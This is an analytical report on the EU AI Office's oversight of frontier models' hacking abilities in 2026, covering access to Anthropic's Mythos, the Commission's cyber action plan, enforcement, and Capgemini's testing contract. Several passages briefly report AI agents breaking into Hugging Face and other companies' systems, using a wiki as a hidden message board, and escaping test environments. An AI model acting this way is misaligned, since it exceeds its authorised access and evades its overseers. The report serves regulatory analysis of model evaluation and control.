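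If the gap between closed and open-weight models stayed the same, an open-weight model with the abilities of GPT-6 Astra would appear in the first months of 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the recent jumps of the closed ones. It still gives the AI Office a reason to treat a "Critical" rating for a closed model as a sign that defenders have limited time to prepare, even if that model's safeguards are excellent.

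### Abilities that nobody thought to test for

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

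A fixed set of tasks could hardly have predicted this. AISI's puzzles include cryptography, but whoever writes a puzzle has to know the weakness to hide a flag behind it. A model could solve every puzzle without anyone learning whether it could break a method that experts believe to be sound. The AI Office plans to keep the puzzles private, which prevents leaks but doesn't help with this problem.

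Open-ended tests have a better chance of revealing new abilities. Testers set a goal without knowing how to reach it, then check the result. This is often easy; for example, they can check whether a model has broken a code by having it read a secret message. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber both work this way. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, and AISI had seen nothing like it on its earlier ranges. Those ranges might have taken longer to reveal this ability, because their planted routes gave the models less need to invent anything.

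But someone still has to choose the goal, and a team that only tests whether a model can attack company networks will not learn that it can also break codes. A contract worth an estimated 2 million euros cannot pay for long runs in many fields, while the providers have far more computing power and use their models for research every day. The AI Office will therefore probably hear about most unexpected abilities from the companies, if it hears about them at all. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may not help much, since a discovery during internal testing has not yet harmed anyone.

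## April to August 2026: restricted models, the EU action plan and new enforcement powers

Until August 2026 the AI Office could only ask companies what their models could do, and in April this became a political problem. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos on 7 April but did not offer it to the public, according to Esrot's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission*. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, a limited group of organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before other models became equally good at hacking.

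### The dispute over access to Mythos

Most members of the group were American. Schaefer (2026) named Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, along with government agencies, in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the UK AI Security Institute could test the model too, but no EU authority could. Schaefer warned that European banks, software companies and governments had no chance to test their defences against it.

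Restricting a model that is good at hacking is a reasonable precaution, but it also lets the provider choose who can prepare first. A bank in New York could use Mythos to search its payment software for security flaws while a bank in Frankfurt waited for access. The Frankfurt bank would still benefit from fixes to software that both banks use, but nobody would be using Mythos to check the programs it had written itself.

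On 4 May the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that Anthropic had briefed Commission officials on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. The Parliament Magazine reported that the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times by 12 May. Officials can ask questions in a briefing, but they still have to trust the company's test results.

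OpenAI was more forthcoming, presumably in part because its rival Anthropic was attracting criticism. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

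In a parliamentary debate on 19 May, the Czech Green member Markéta Gregorová wanted the EU to get access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Elena Kountoura, of the Left group, said that models with offensive cyber capabilities must not be freely accessible without supervision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Anthropic's restrictions, which had prompted Gregorová's complaint, partly met Kountoura's demand.

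The AI Act was of little help before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. It is also doubtful whether a provider that supplies a model to nobody in the EU has placed it on the EU market, so many of the Act's duties might not apply to a launch limited to American partners.

#### From an offer to actual access

At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the first EU agency to do so, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

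ENISA could not start using the model until the EU had set up a secure way to do so, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Security mattered because anyone who stole ENISA's login details would have a powerful hacking tool. The talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, heise online reported, citing the *Financial Times*. If ENISA used the model to examine an EU network, Anthropic, an American company, might learn where that network was weak.

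In June the US government barred foreign nationals and companies from Anthropic's latest models, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, raised the ban with the Trump administration. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA had not yet led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US Department of Commerce lifted the restrictions soon afterwards, after Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

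A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a successor to the April model, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that ENISA was by then testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The confirmation came more than three months after the offer, and the American ban explains only part of the delay.

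### How many people the AI Office has

The Mythos affair led Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, to ask how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's members had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. ENISA also supported the Commission department that includes the Office.

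A Commission official gave slightly different figures at the end of July: 145 staff, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported them without explaining the difference, which may come from departures or a different way of counting. By this count, about half of the Office's staff work in the two teams closest to enforcement.

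The Code's drafters expected at most 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. With that many, the safety team would have two or three people for each provider, and they would have to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as hacking. A handful of cyber specialists paid for by the contract would be a noticeable addition.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said that only about 35 people were working on enforcement, a figure that probably covers just the compliance team. She told Soares that the Office should concentrate them on the few providers with the most capable models. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two teams had a combined 72 people in July.

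McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares had written a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account is more specific about the procedure, so the new team probably did not exist when enforcement began.

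Besides the problem of money, the EU AI Office has trouble finding suitable people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* earlier described vacancies in leading positions, including head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and he will support work on testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

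### The Action Plan of 7 July 2026

Member states had been pressing the Commission for a strategy since April, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The Commission responded with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains nine "key actions". Several concern ordinary security work, such as repairing open-source software faster, but the most relevant here concern who tests advanced models and who gets to use them.

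#### Testing models before release

The Commission wants the EU to get better at evaluating the most advanced models before their release. It argues that outside evaluation is becoming good practice, as in other risky industries, but that most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU. The Mythos affair supports this argument, since Britain's institute was testing the model while ENISA was still waiting for an invitation. The institute's record of competent and discreet testing may have helped it get access.

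The Commission will propose criteria for the external evaluators that signatories of the Code of Practice must use. This could help smaller European testing firms, which would know what they had to prove. But until more firms qualify, strict criteria could make it easier for signatories to use the Code's exception for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

The larger project is an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models, planned for 2027. The Commission will invite organisations to set it up. The capacity would test what models can do and how well providers' safeguards work, and give early warning of new risks. Its work must include cybersecurity. The word "capacity" leaves open whether this will be one institute or a network of several.

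Providers could use the capacity as a European alternative to American and British evaluators. Its findings would reach the AI Office along with signatories' Model Reports. The Commission adds in a footnote that the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body" and will support compliance only through its evaluations. It could report that a model's safeguards were weak, but it could not issue or refuse a certificate required for release.

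The capacity and the Capgemini consortium have separate origins. The consortium works for the AI Office, while much of the capacity's work would be for providers. It would make sense for the two to share methods, as long as the AI Office's private tests stayed private, but the Commission has not announced any such arrangement.

#### Access for defenders

The plan also responds directly to the dispute over Mythos. The Commission will work with ENISA to write a "Blueprint for structured access", guidance on how providers can give European organisations access to models with strong cyber capabilities. It is meant to cover public authorities, critical infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, and to set criteria for choosing them and security conditions for their access. Providers would also tell the EU early about any planned restricted launches.

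The Blueprint will impose no new obligations, so a company could repeat Anthropic's April 2026 launch without violating it. However, the company would find it harder to explain why a European power company that met the published criteria had to wait.

The Blueprint should also include emergency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access. The June ban had just shown that this could happen. The Commission will also look into joint purchasing, which might give EU countries more bargaining power than they have alone. Neither measure would have got around an American export ban, so the best preparation would probably be a second model, even a weaker one, from another country.

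A separate testing platform, run by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is for organisations that want to use AI to defend their own systems. A hospital, for example, could test whether a model repairs flaws in a replica of its network without disrupting anything. Participants would arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs.

The Commission says the platform is not for judging whether models comply with the AI Act. A hospital checking whether a model is useful and reliable needs different skills and equipment from a risk evaluator checking what a criminal could do with it. A model could do well on the platform and still pose a systemic risk.

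#### Was the plan too timid?

The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique called the plan timid in *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité*, objecting that the Commission had announced intentions but had no power to constrain models that are mostly American. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, likewise described the plan as mostly recommendations that relied on negotiated access to American models.

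Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The Commission reasoned that the AI Act and EU cybersecurity laws already formed a solid framework if governments and companies implemented them properly. It presented the plan as a first, targeted response and promised to adapt it as the technology developed.

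The critics are right about access for defenders, because nothing in the plan can make an American company give its model to a bank in Frankfurt. Their argument is weaker if they mean that the EU has no power over American models at all, since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect less than a month after the plan appeared. But the Commission can only use these powers to keep a dangerous model out of the EU or make it safer, not to make a company offer a useful one there. Withdrawing a model that European defenders rely on could also leave them worse off.

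The Commission wrote that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe would remain a vulnerable user of systems that others could suddenly switch off. It sees developing frontier models in Europe as the remedy, which would take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. It is putting about 200 million euros into research on AI for cybersecurity and on the security of AI by the end of the current EU budget period. That money has a different purpose, but developing frontier models would take at least a thousand times as much, so European defenders will probably depend on American models for years.

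#### What the Commission has delivered

Seven of the nine actions have dates in 2026. Two of these, security guidance and better handling of newly found flaws, are continuing tasks that were to start in the third quarter, so they have no single product to be judged by. The other five are due in the fourth quarter: the access Blueprint, the testing platform, a pilot campaign to secure open-source software, a competition for AI that repairs flaws, and training modules for security staff.

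By early December the Blueprint did not appear to have been published. The European Commission's page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November, still described the Blueprint, the testing platform and the competition as future work. Official pages can be out of date, and the quarter had a few weeks left. The state of the open-source campaign and the training modules is less clear. The evaluation capacity is not due until 2027.

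### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Enforcement began on 2 August. Providers have an extra year for older models, but this did not apply to Mythos or GPT-6 Astra, the models that had caused or would cause the most alarm, because both date from 2026.

The AI Office also opened a confidential channel where people who work with providers can report possible violations. This could be important for cyber risk, because an engineer may know about a hacking ability that the company has not reported. The 60-member scientific panel had recently held its first meeting.

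#### The first requests for information

The new powers took effect just after two of the summer's security failures became public. Soares reported that an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both providers told the Commission before they told the public. Officials said they would see whether a more formal follow-up was necessary.

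The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He saw the requests as the end of a very cooperative first year.

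Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked what access providers give external evaluators and how providers respond to the evaluators' safety recommendations. It also asked about protection against model theft, including by other AI systems, and about monitoring after release. The answers could show the AI Office whether external evaluation under the Code affects releases in practice.

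Reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients of the requests. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) names both, along with Google DeepMind. Cornelißen, relying on Agence Europe, wrote in September that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, and that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were included.

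In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It is still uncertain whether these requests were part of the August round or came later.

#### Incident reports and the threat of a recall

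On 5 September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Cornelißen considers the date important because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. It is unclear whether the misuse of the wiki was serious enough to trigger the Act's duty to report without undue delay.

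On 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. The statement did not commit the Commission to anything, but it may have encouraged companies to answer the requests they had received carefully.

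Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Act was not enough to regulate frontier models, particularly on cybersecurity.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a narrower dispute over whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. A provider could cite the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. The Commission's case would be easier if the model was already on the EU market, because the provider would then have had to control its systemic risks anyway.

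By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent requests for information, but there was no public sign that it had used its power to evaluate a model, ordered a restriction or imposed a fine. Euronews and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both described the Commission's inquiries as an investigation, but the confirmed steps are more modest. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and Astra are not known to be evaluations under the AI Act, and the access to Mythos 5 came from negotiations with Anthropic.

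Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and a hasty decision later overturned in court would do more harm than a slow one. But Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and the six months end in early February 2027.

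## November 2026: the cyber contract and the independence of its contractors

Capgemini announced the cyber contract on 5 November 2026, three months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. It listed four tasks: modelling risks, building tests, designing compliance methods and assessing models on demand. It left out the regular briefings and the use of existing public tests, which the tender also required, probably to keep the text short.

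Capgemini says the contract is part of the EU's AI safety programme, which develops ways to measure what general-purpose models can do and to identify those that pose systemic risks. Andrea Falleni, who runs the company's business in Southern Europe, promised to combine scientific rigour with practical experience but didn't explain how the tests would work.

The consortium claims expertise in cyber risk management, operational security, AI evaluation and conformity assessment. Capgemini does not say which partner covers which field, but AI evaluation and conformity assessment sound like the work of LNE, the public laboratory, and the other two like the work of the consultancies.

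ITPro's report of 10 November goes further than the French announcement. Woollacott suggested that mandatory audits could follow, and wrote that the consortium aims to standardise adversarial testing, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the evaluation of offensive cyber capabilities. The idea of standardising may come from Capgemini's statement that Europe needs robust and harmonised evaluation frameworks. The contract can help the AI Office test every company's models in the same way, because the contractors have to write a reference procedure, but a contract with three outside organisations can't make all companies adopt the same tests.

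### Details that are not public

Capgemini did not disclose the price, the duration or any subcontractors. The lot had an estimated value of 2 million euros and the parallel CBRN contract lasts three years, but the signed cyber contract may differ in value and length. An award notice would normally give the price, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

The subcontractors could matter more than the price. In the CBRN lot, the subcontractor Equistamp builds the evaluations. If the cyber consortium divides its work similarly, an unnamed company may employ the people who write the hacking tests. That company's ties to AI providers would then be as relevant as Capgemini's.

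It is also unclear which models the consortium will test and what access it will have. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are the easiest to obtain, because the testers can download them and run them on their own machines. The testers could pay to use a closed model as ordinary customers, but its safeguards would stay on, and the provider could record the AI Office's private test tasks. For a version without safeguards, the Office would need the provider's consent or a formal evaluation under Article 92. Two assessments of the same model could therefore give very different results depending on how the Office got access.

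### The partners' experience

Capgemini already does sensitive security work for the EU. In December, Capgemini (2025) announced that it, Airbus Protect, PwC and the security firm NVISO had won a four-year contract to provide cybersecurity services to 71 EU institutions, bodies and agencies. The work includes responding to incidents, managing risk and training staff. The Commission's department for digital services chose this group for all three parts of the contract, so the Commission evidently trusts Capgemini with information that would be useful to an attacker.

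Wavestone works for ENISA, helping to design, build and maintain a single platform for reporting vulnerabilities and security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products (Wavestone, 2026). The IT company Uni Systems leads the project. This experience could be useful when a model finds an unknown flaw in real software during a test, because the testers must then report it to the right people without exposing it to attackers.

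LNE has the closest connection to AI evaluation. In 2021 it introduced a certification for the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems. LNE and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, are both founding members of INESIA, the institute for AI evaluation and security that the French government set up in early 2025. LNE can therefore draw on ANSSI's knowledge of how states and criminals attack networks. But certifying a company's processes is quite different from testing whether a model can take over a network.

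None of these jobs is a test of a frontier model's hacking ability. Capgemini cites no such test by any of the three partners in its announcement, though they may have run some confidentially for clients. SecureBio, by contrast, brought a published record of testing models to the CBRN lot.

Some of the necessary skills carry over from ordinary security work. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, know how to build a realistic practice network and can tell a serious attack from a lucky shortcut. Getting a model to perform at its best is a newer skill, and a team of excellent hackers who lack it could easily conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

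### Capgemini's business with AI companies

Capgemini earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, often with models from providers that the AI Office supervises. In February 2024, Capgemini (2024) announced an alliance with the French company Mistral AI and plans to build Mistral's models into its services for clients. In May 2025, Capgemini expanded the partnership together with the German software company SAP and promised more than 50 ready-made applications for regulated industries.

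Capgemini's relationship with OpenAI is closer than an ordinary reseller's. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (February 2026) announced multi-year partnerships with Capgemini and three other consultancies to help customers use OpenAI's platform for AI agents. The consultancies set up dedicated teams. OpenAI certifies the staff and gives the partners technical support, information about its plans and access to its research teams. Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, said the partnership put the company "at the cutting edge of what's possible".

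Capgemini is also a Global Premier Partner of Anthropic, and one of the products it helps clients deploy is called Cyber. Capgemini's web page *Advancing trusted enterprise AI with Anthropic* describes Anthropic's AI as "built with safety and reliability at their core". The consortium could be asked to assess whether that is true of a particular Claude model.

In April 2026, Capgemini (2026) announced a centre for Google's business AI, with engineers who work alongside Google's own at clients' offices. Capgemini has also partnered with Microsoft for more than two decades. In February 2026, Capgemini (2026) presented new services that run on Microsoft's cloud, including AI-based cyber defence for organisations that want more control over their data.

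SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none of the four consultancies worked only with OpenAI, and Quinn noted in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all of them already had deals with its rivals. Capgemini therefore has less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic than a firm that worked with only one of them. But it shares its partners' interest in companies adopting advanced models quickly and with few restrictions, because it earns more when they do.

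Capgemini also belongs to AION, a French consortium bidding to build one of the EU's "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running models. According to the French energy company EDF, the other members include EDF, Orange and the iliad Group. If the bid succeeds, Capgemini will have another reason to want European AI development to grow, although promoting that growth is also the Commission's policy.

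### How a conflict of interest could affect the work

Capgemini's commercial interests could influence decisions that leave room for judgement, perhaps without anyone intending it. There is no evidence that the company has favoured a provider or broken a rule.

Suppose the consortium has to recommend when a model's hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards. One draft sets the threshold at taking over a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts, and another sets it at 6 of 10. Both are defensible. A model that succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts would cross only the lower threshold. If the Commission restricted the model as a result, Capgemini's clients might have to postpone projects its consultants were working on. An expert who knows this could find the arguments for the higher threshold a little more convincing.

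The risk is smaller for tests with a clear result, such as whether the model retrieves the hidden text. The AI Office can compare the score with those of the provider and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a large difference would lead to questions. The Office has no similar check on a threshold, because providers' own thresholds differ so much.

Confidential information is another concern. Capgemini will know at least some of the Office's private tests, and some of its employees talk to OpenAI's and Google's engineers as part of their jobs. A careless remark about the kind of network used in a test could help a provider prepare for it. What OpenAI tells Capgemini about its plans might also help the consortium design tests for the next model, but Capgemini has presumably promised to keep them confidential.

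Finally, the consortium will design methods for checking compliance, and a consultancy like Capgemini can also sell advice on how to comply. A provider might reasonably expect the best advice on passing a check from the firm that designed it. Nothing suggests that Capgemini plans to sell such advice, and the contract may forbid it.

### What the rules say about conflicting interests

EU procurement law calls this problem "professional conflicting interests". *Professional conflicting interests*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), quotes the definition in the 2024 Financial Regulation, which governs spending from the EU budget. A company has such interests if its past or current professional activities "affect or risk affecting" its ability to perform a contract independently, impartially and objectively. Nobody has to prove that the company's work was biased, but the Commission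 must judge whether ordinary business partnerships create enough of a risk.

#### The BlackRock case

A similar judgement was disputed earlier, when the Commission hired BlackRock Investment Management to study how EU banking rules could take account of environmental and social goals. BlackRock manages investments, so it had a financial interest in the subject. After three complaints, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, examined the Commission's files and questioned its representatives about the award.

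In November 2020 the European Ombudsman (2020) found no maladministration, but said the rules were not robust or clear enough for officials to find a conflict of interest outside a very narrow range of cases. She asked the Commission to improve its guidelines for assessing bidders and to consider strengthening the Financial Regulation. In April 2021 the Commission replied that it was considering changes, including requiring bidders to disclose conflicts, according to Agence Europe's *‘BlackRock’ case, Commission responds to European Ombudsman’s recommendations*. The current definition comes from the version of the regulation adopted in September 2024.

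Capgemini resembles BlackRock in one important way. The business that creates its possible conflict of interest also helps qualify it for the job. However, BlackRock was to advise on policy for its own industry, while much of the cyber contract is technical work whose results others can check. The resemblance is strongest for thresholds, where the contractors' advice comes closest to policy.

#### Stricter rules for other advisers

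The AI Act's scientific panel has a much simpler rule. Its members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their two-year term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Even a small consulting contract with OpenAI would keep a professor off the panel, while Capgemini can lead the cyber consortium despite its multi-year OpenAI partnership.

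Panel members can issue formal warnings under the Act and contractors only assist the Office, which is a reason to treat them differently. But the contractors may have more practical influence on how the Office understands cyber risk, because they will spend months on the risk models and tests, while panel members have other jobs.

The rules for independent experts appointed under Article 92 fall somewhere between the two, because the Commission only has to weigh their recent contracts with providers. The European Commission's July 2026 regulation also requires them to declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The Commission can end the appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on an expert's independence.

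If the Commission wanted Capgemini to carry out such an evaluation of an OpenAI model in early 2027, it would have to weigh Capgemini's current partnership with OpenAI. A provider that has no agreement with Capgemini could object that a business partner of its competitors was examining its model and learning its secrets. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude Capgemini in either case, but the Commission would need a good justification for choosing it if the evaluation led to a fine.

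The cyber contract is not known to include an appointment of this kind, so these rules may never apply to it. Capgemini did not mention any safeguards against conflicts of interest in its announcement, but the Commission may have required some in the contract or examined possible conflicts when it assessed the bids.

### The case for a large consultancy

A strict ban on ties to AI companies would leave the Commission with very few bidders. Irregular, which has some of the best public results on hacking ability, evaluated GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and AI companies are the natural customers for any firm with that skill. A small firm with one or two such customers may also depend on them more than Capgemini does. Capgemini had revenue of 22.5 billion euros in 2025, so it would survive losing one AI company's goodwill.

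Capgemini's size also has practical advantages. With more than 410,000 employees, it can replace a specialist who leaves, which a team of six might struggle to do halfway through a three-year contract. It could perhaps also recruit programmers and security staff of different skill levels for an uplift study, although they wouldn't act as criminals do. The partners should know how to protect secret tests, because the EU relies on Capgemini to help defend its own networks.

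The AI Office will benefit from Capgemini's size only if the company assigns some of its best security specialists to the contract. Capgemini has little direct financial reason to do so, because the lot's estimated value is less than the company's average hourly revenue in 2025. It may do so anyway for the prestige, or to win more work from the Commission. Wanting more work could make it eager to please the AI Office, which would partly offset its interest in pleasing providers.

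Choosing Capgemini seems defensible, but the Commission should explain how it is managing the company's ties to providers. It could publish the consortium's declarations of interest and confirm that the people who write the tests do no work with AI companies. If LNE has no similar commercial ties, it could lead the assessment whenever the model belongs to one of Capgemini's partners. The AI Office's own staff could draft the final thresholds from the consortium's evidence, which would take more of their time but keep the decisions most open to dispute within the regulator. None of these steps would reveal the content of secret tests.

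## Whether technical audits before release will become mandatory

Woollacott suggests that mandatory audits could follow but names no law, official or date. The Capgemini contract can't itself create a duty for providers, but it could make audits more likely by giving the AI Office a test method and thresholds. The Commission, the EU's lawmakers or a court would have to make audits compulsory.

### How a legal duty could arise

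| Route | Who decides | When | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter use of existing powers | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Any time since August 2026 | Partly: requests for information, but no known evaluation or order |
| Revised Code of Practice | The AI Office and those who help draft the Code; providers choose whether to sign | No date | No known revision |
| Criteria for external evaluators | The Commission | No date | Yes: call for views in June 2026, formal promise in July |
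| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Perhaps 2028 | Not known for models |
| Amendment of the AI Act | Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission | Probably not before late 2027 | No known proposal |

The European Commission could try to impose audits without any new rules. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and in July the Commission called outside evaluation an emerging best practice. Once nearly every leading provider uses outside evaluators, the Commission could argue that a company that tests only in-house has fallen below the state of the art. The company could reasonably reply that Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", which seems to leave the choice to the provider. The Court of Justice might have to settle the dispute, probably years after the release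 that started it.

Binding commitments would be quicker. If the AI Office evaluated a model after an incident and found its safeguards weak, the provider might offer to have outsiders test every later model before release. The Commission could make that offer binding, and audits would then be mandatory for that company. This is probably the most likely way for a first compulsory audit to come about, and the Commission may already have an opportunity to seek such a commitment. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

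Some press reports make the Commission's existing powers sound more like an approval procedure than they are. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but it can do so only in the cases that Article 92 allows, and providers don't have to wait for an evaluation. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reported that companies had to prove their compliance to operate in the EU, but in practice the Commission can demand that proof while the company is already selling the model.

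A revised Code could remove the exceptions that let signatories do without outside evaluators, or require signatories to send the results before release, as Torchio and Goodger want for interim reports. Providers could still refuse to sign. When Meta refused in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code went far beyond the AI Act, and a stricter text might drive away other companies. It would still affect providers that don't sign, because they have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate, and a stricter Code would make that harder.

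The Commission has made more progress on criteria for evaluators. These would determine who may carry out an outside test under the Code, but would not require any more providers to commission one. A harmonised standard would also be voluntary. If it included outside testing, providers that followed it would be presumed compliant, and the others would have to show compliance in another way.

Only an amendment to the AI Act could clearly oblige every provider to obtain an audit and wait for the result before release. The Commission said in July that it planned no new legislation alongside its action plan. It could change its mind, but passing legislation is slow even when lawmakers hurry. The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026, and the original Act took more than three years.

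### What the Digital Omnibus changed

People may expect audits before release partly because the Commission's Omnibus proposal gave the AI Office a role in checking products before sale. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says the Office would carry out pre-market conformity assessments of AI systems under its supervision. These are systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. HackerNoon, citing IAPP, describes a narrower task, covering only some high-risk systems that already needed an outside assessment.

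For example, a company might develop a general-purpose model and use it to build software that identifies people by their faces. If the law required an outside assessment of that software, the AI Office would be responsible for it. The Office would assess the software and its compliance with the rules for high-risk systems, but would not have to find out whether the underlying model could break into a hospital's network.

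The adopted law keeps the split between the Office and national authorities, with exceptions where national authorities supervise a system instead, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The pre-market role also seems to have survived in some form. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the AI Board, which represents the member states, had pre-market conformity assessment on its agenda on 17 September. There is little to assess yet, because the Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027.

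The Omnibus did not change the Act's articles on evaluating and restricting models, so it gives the Commission no mandate to approve a model such as GPT-6 Astra before release. Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026, two months into the dispute over Mythos, so lawmakers could have tried to add model audits to it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), they presented the result as a simplification that kept the law's main provisions. The Office will at least gain some experience of checking products before sale, which could make it easier to extend the procedure to models later.

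### The arguments for mandatory audits

In November 2026, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to the EU's national leaders in the European Council. Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They objected that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules rest on providers' self-declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the computing power used in training. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They are asking the EU to enforce its present rules rather than introduce an audit before every release, but their argument about self-declarations supports both.

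Providers can also influence the result without misreporting any scores. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that they decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. A provider might stop after a model has failed to take over a practice network five times. Its report would be true, but an outsider with a separate budget might have run fifty attempts and seen the model succeed.

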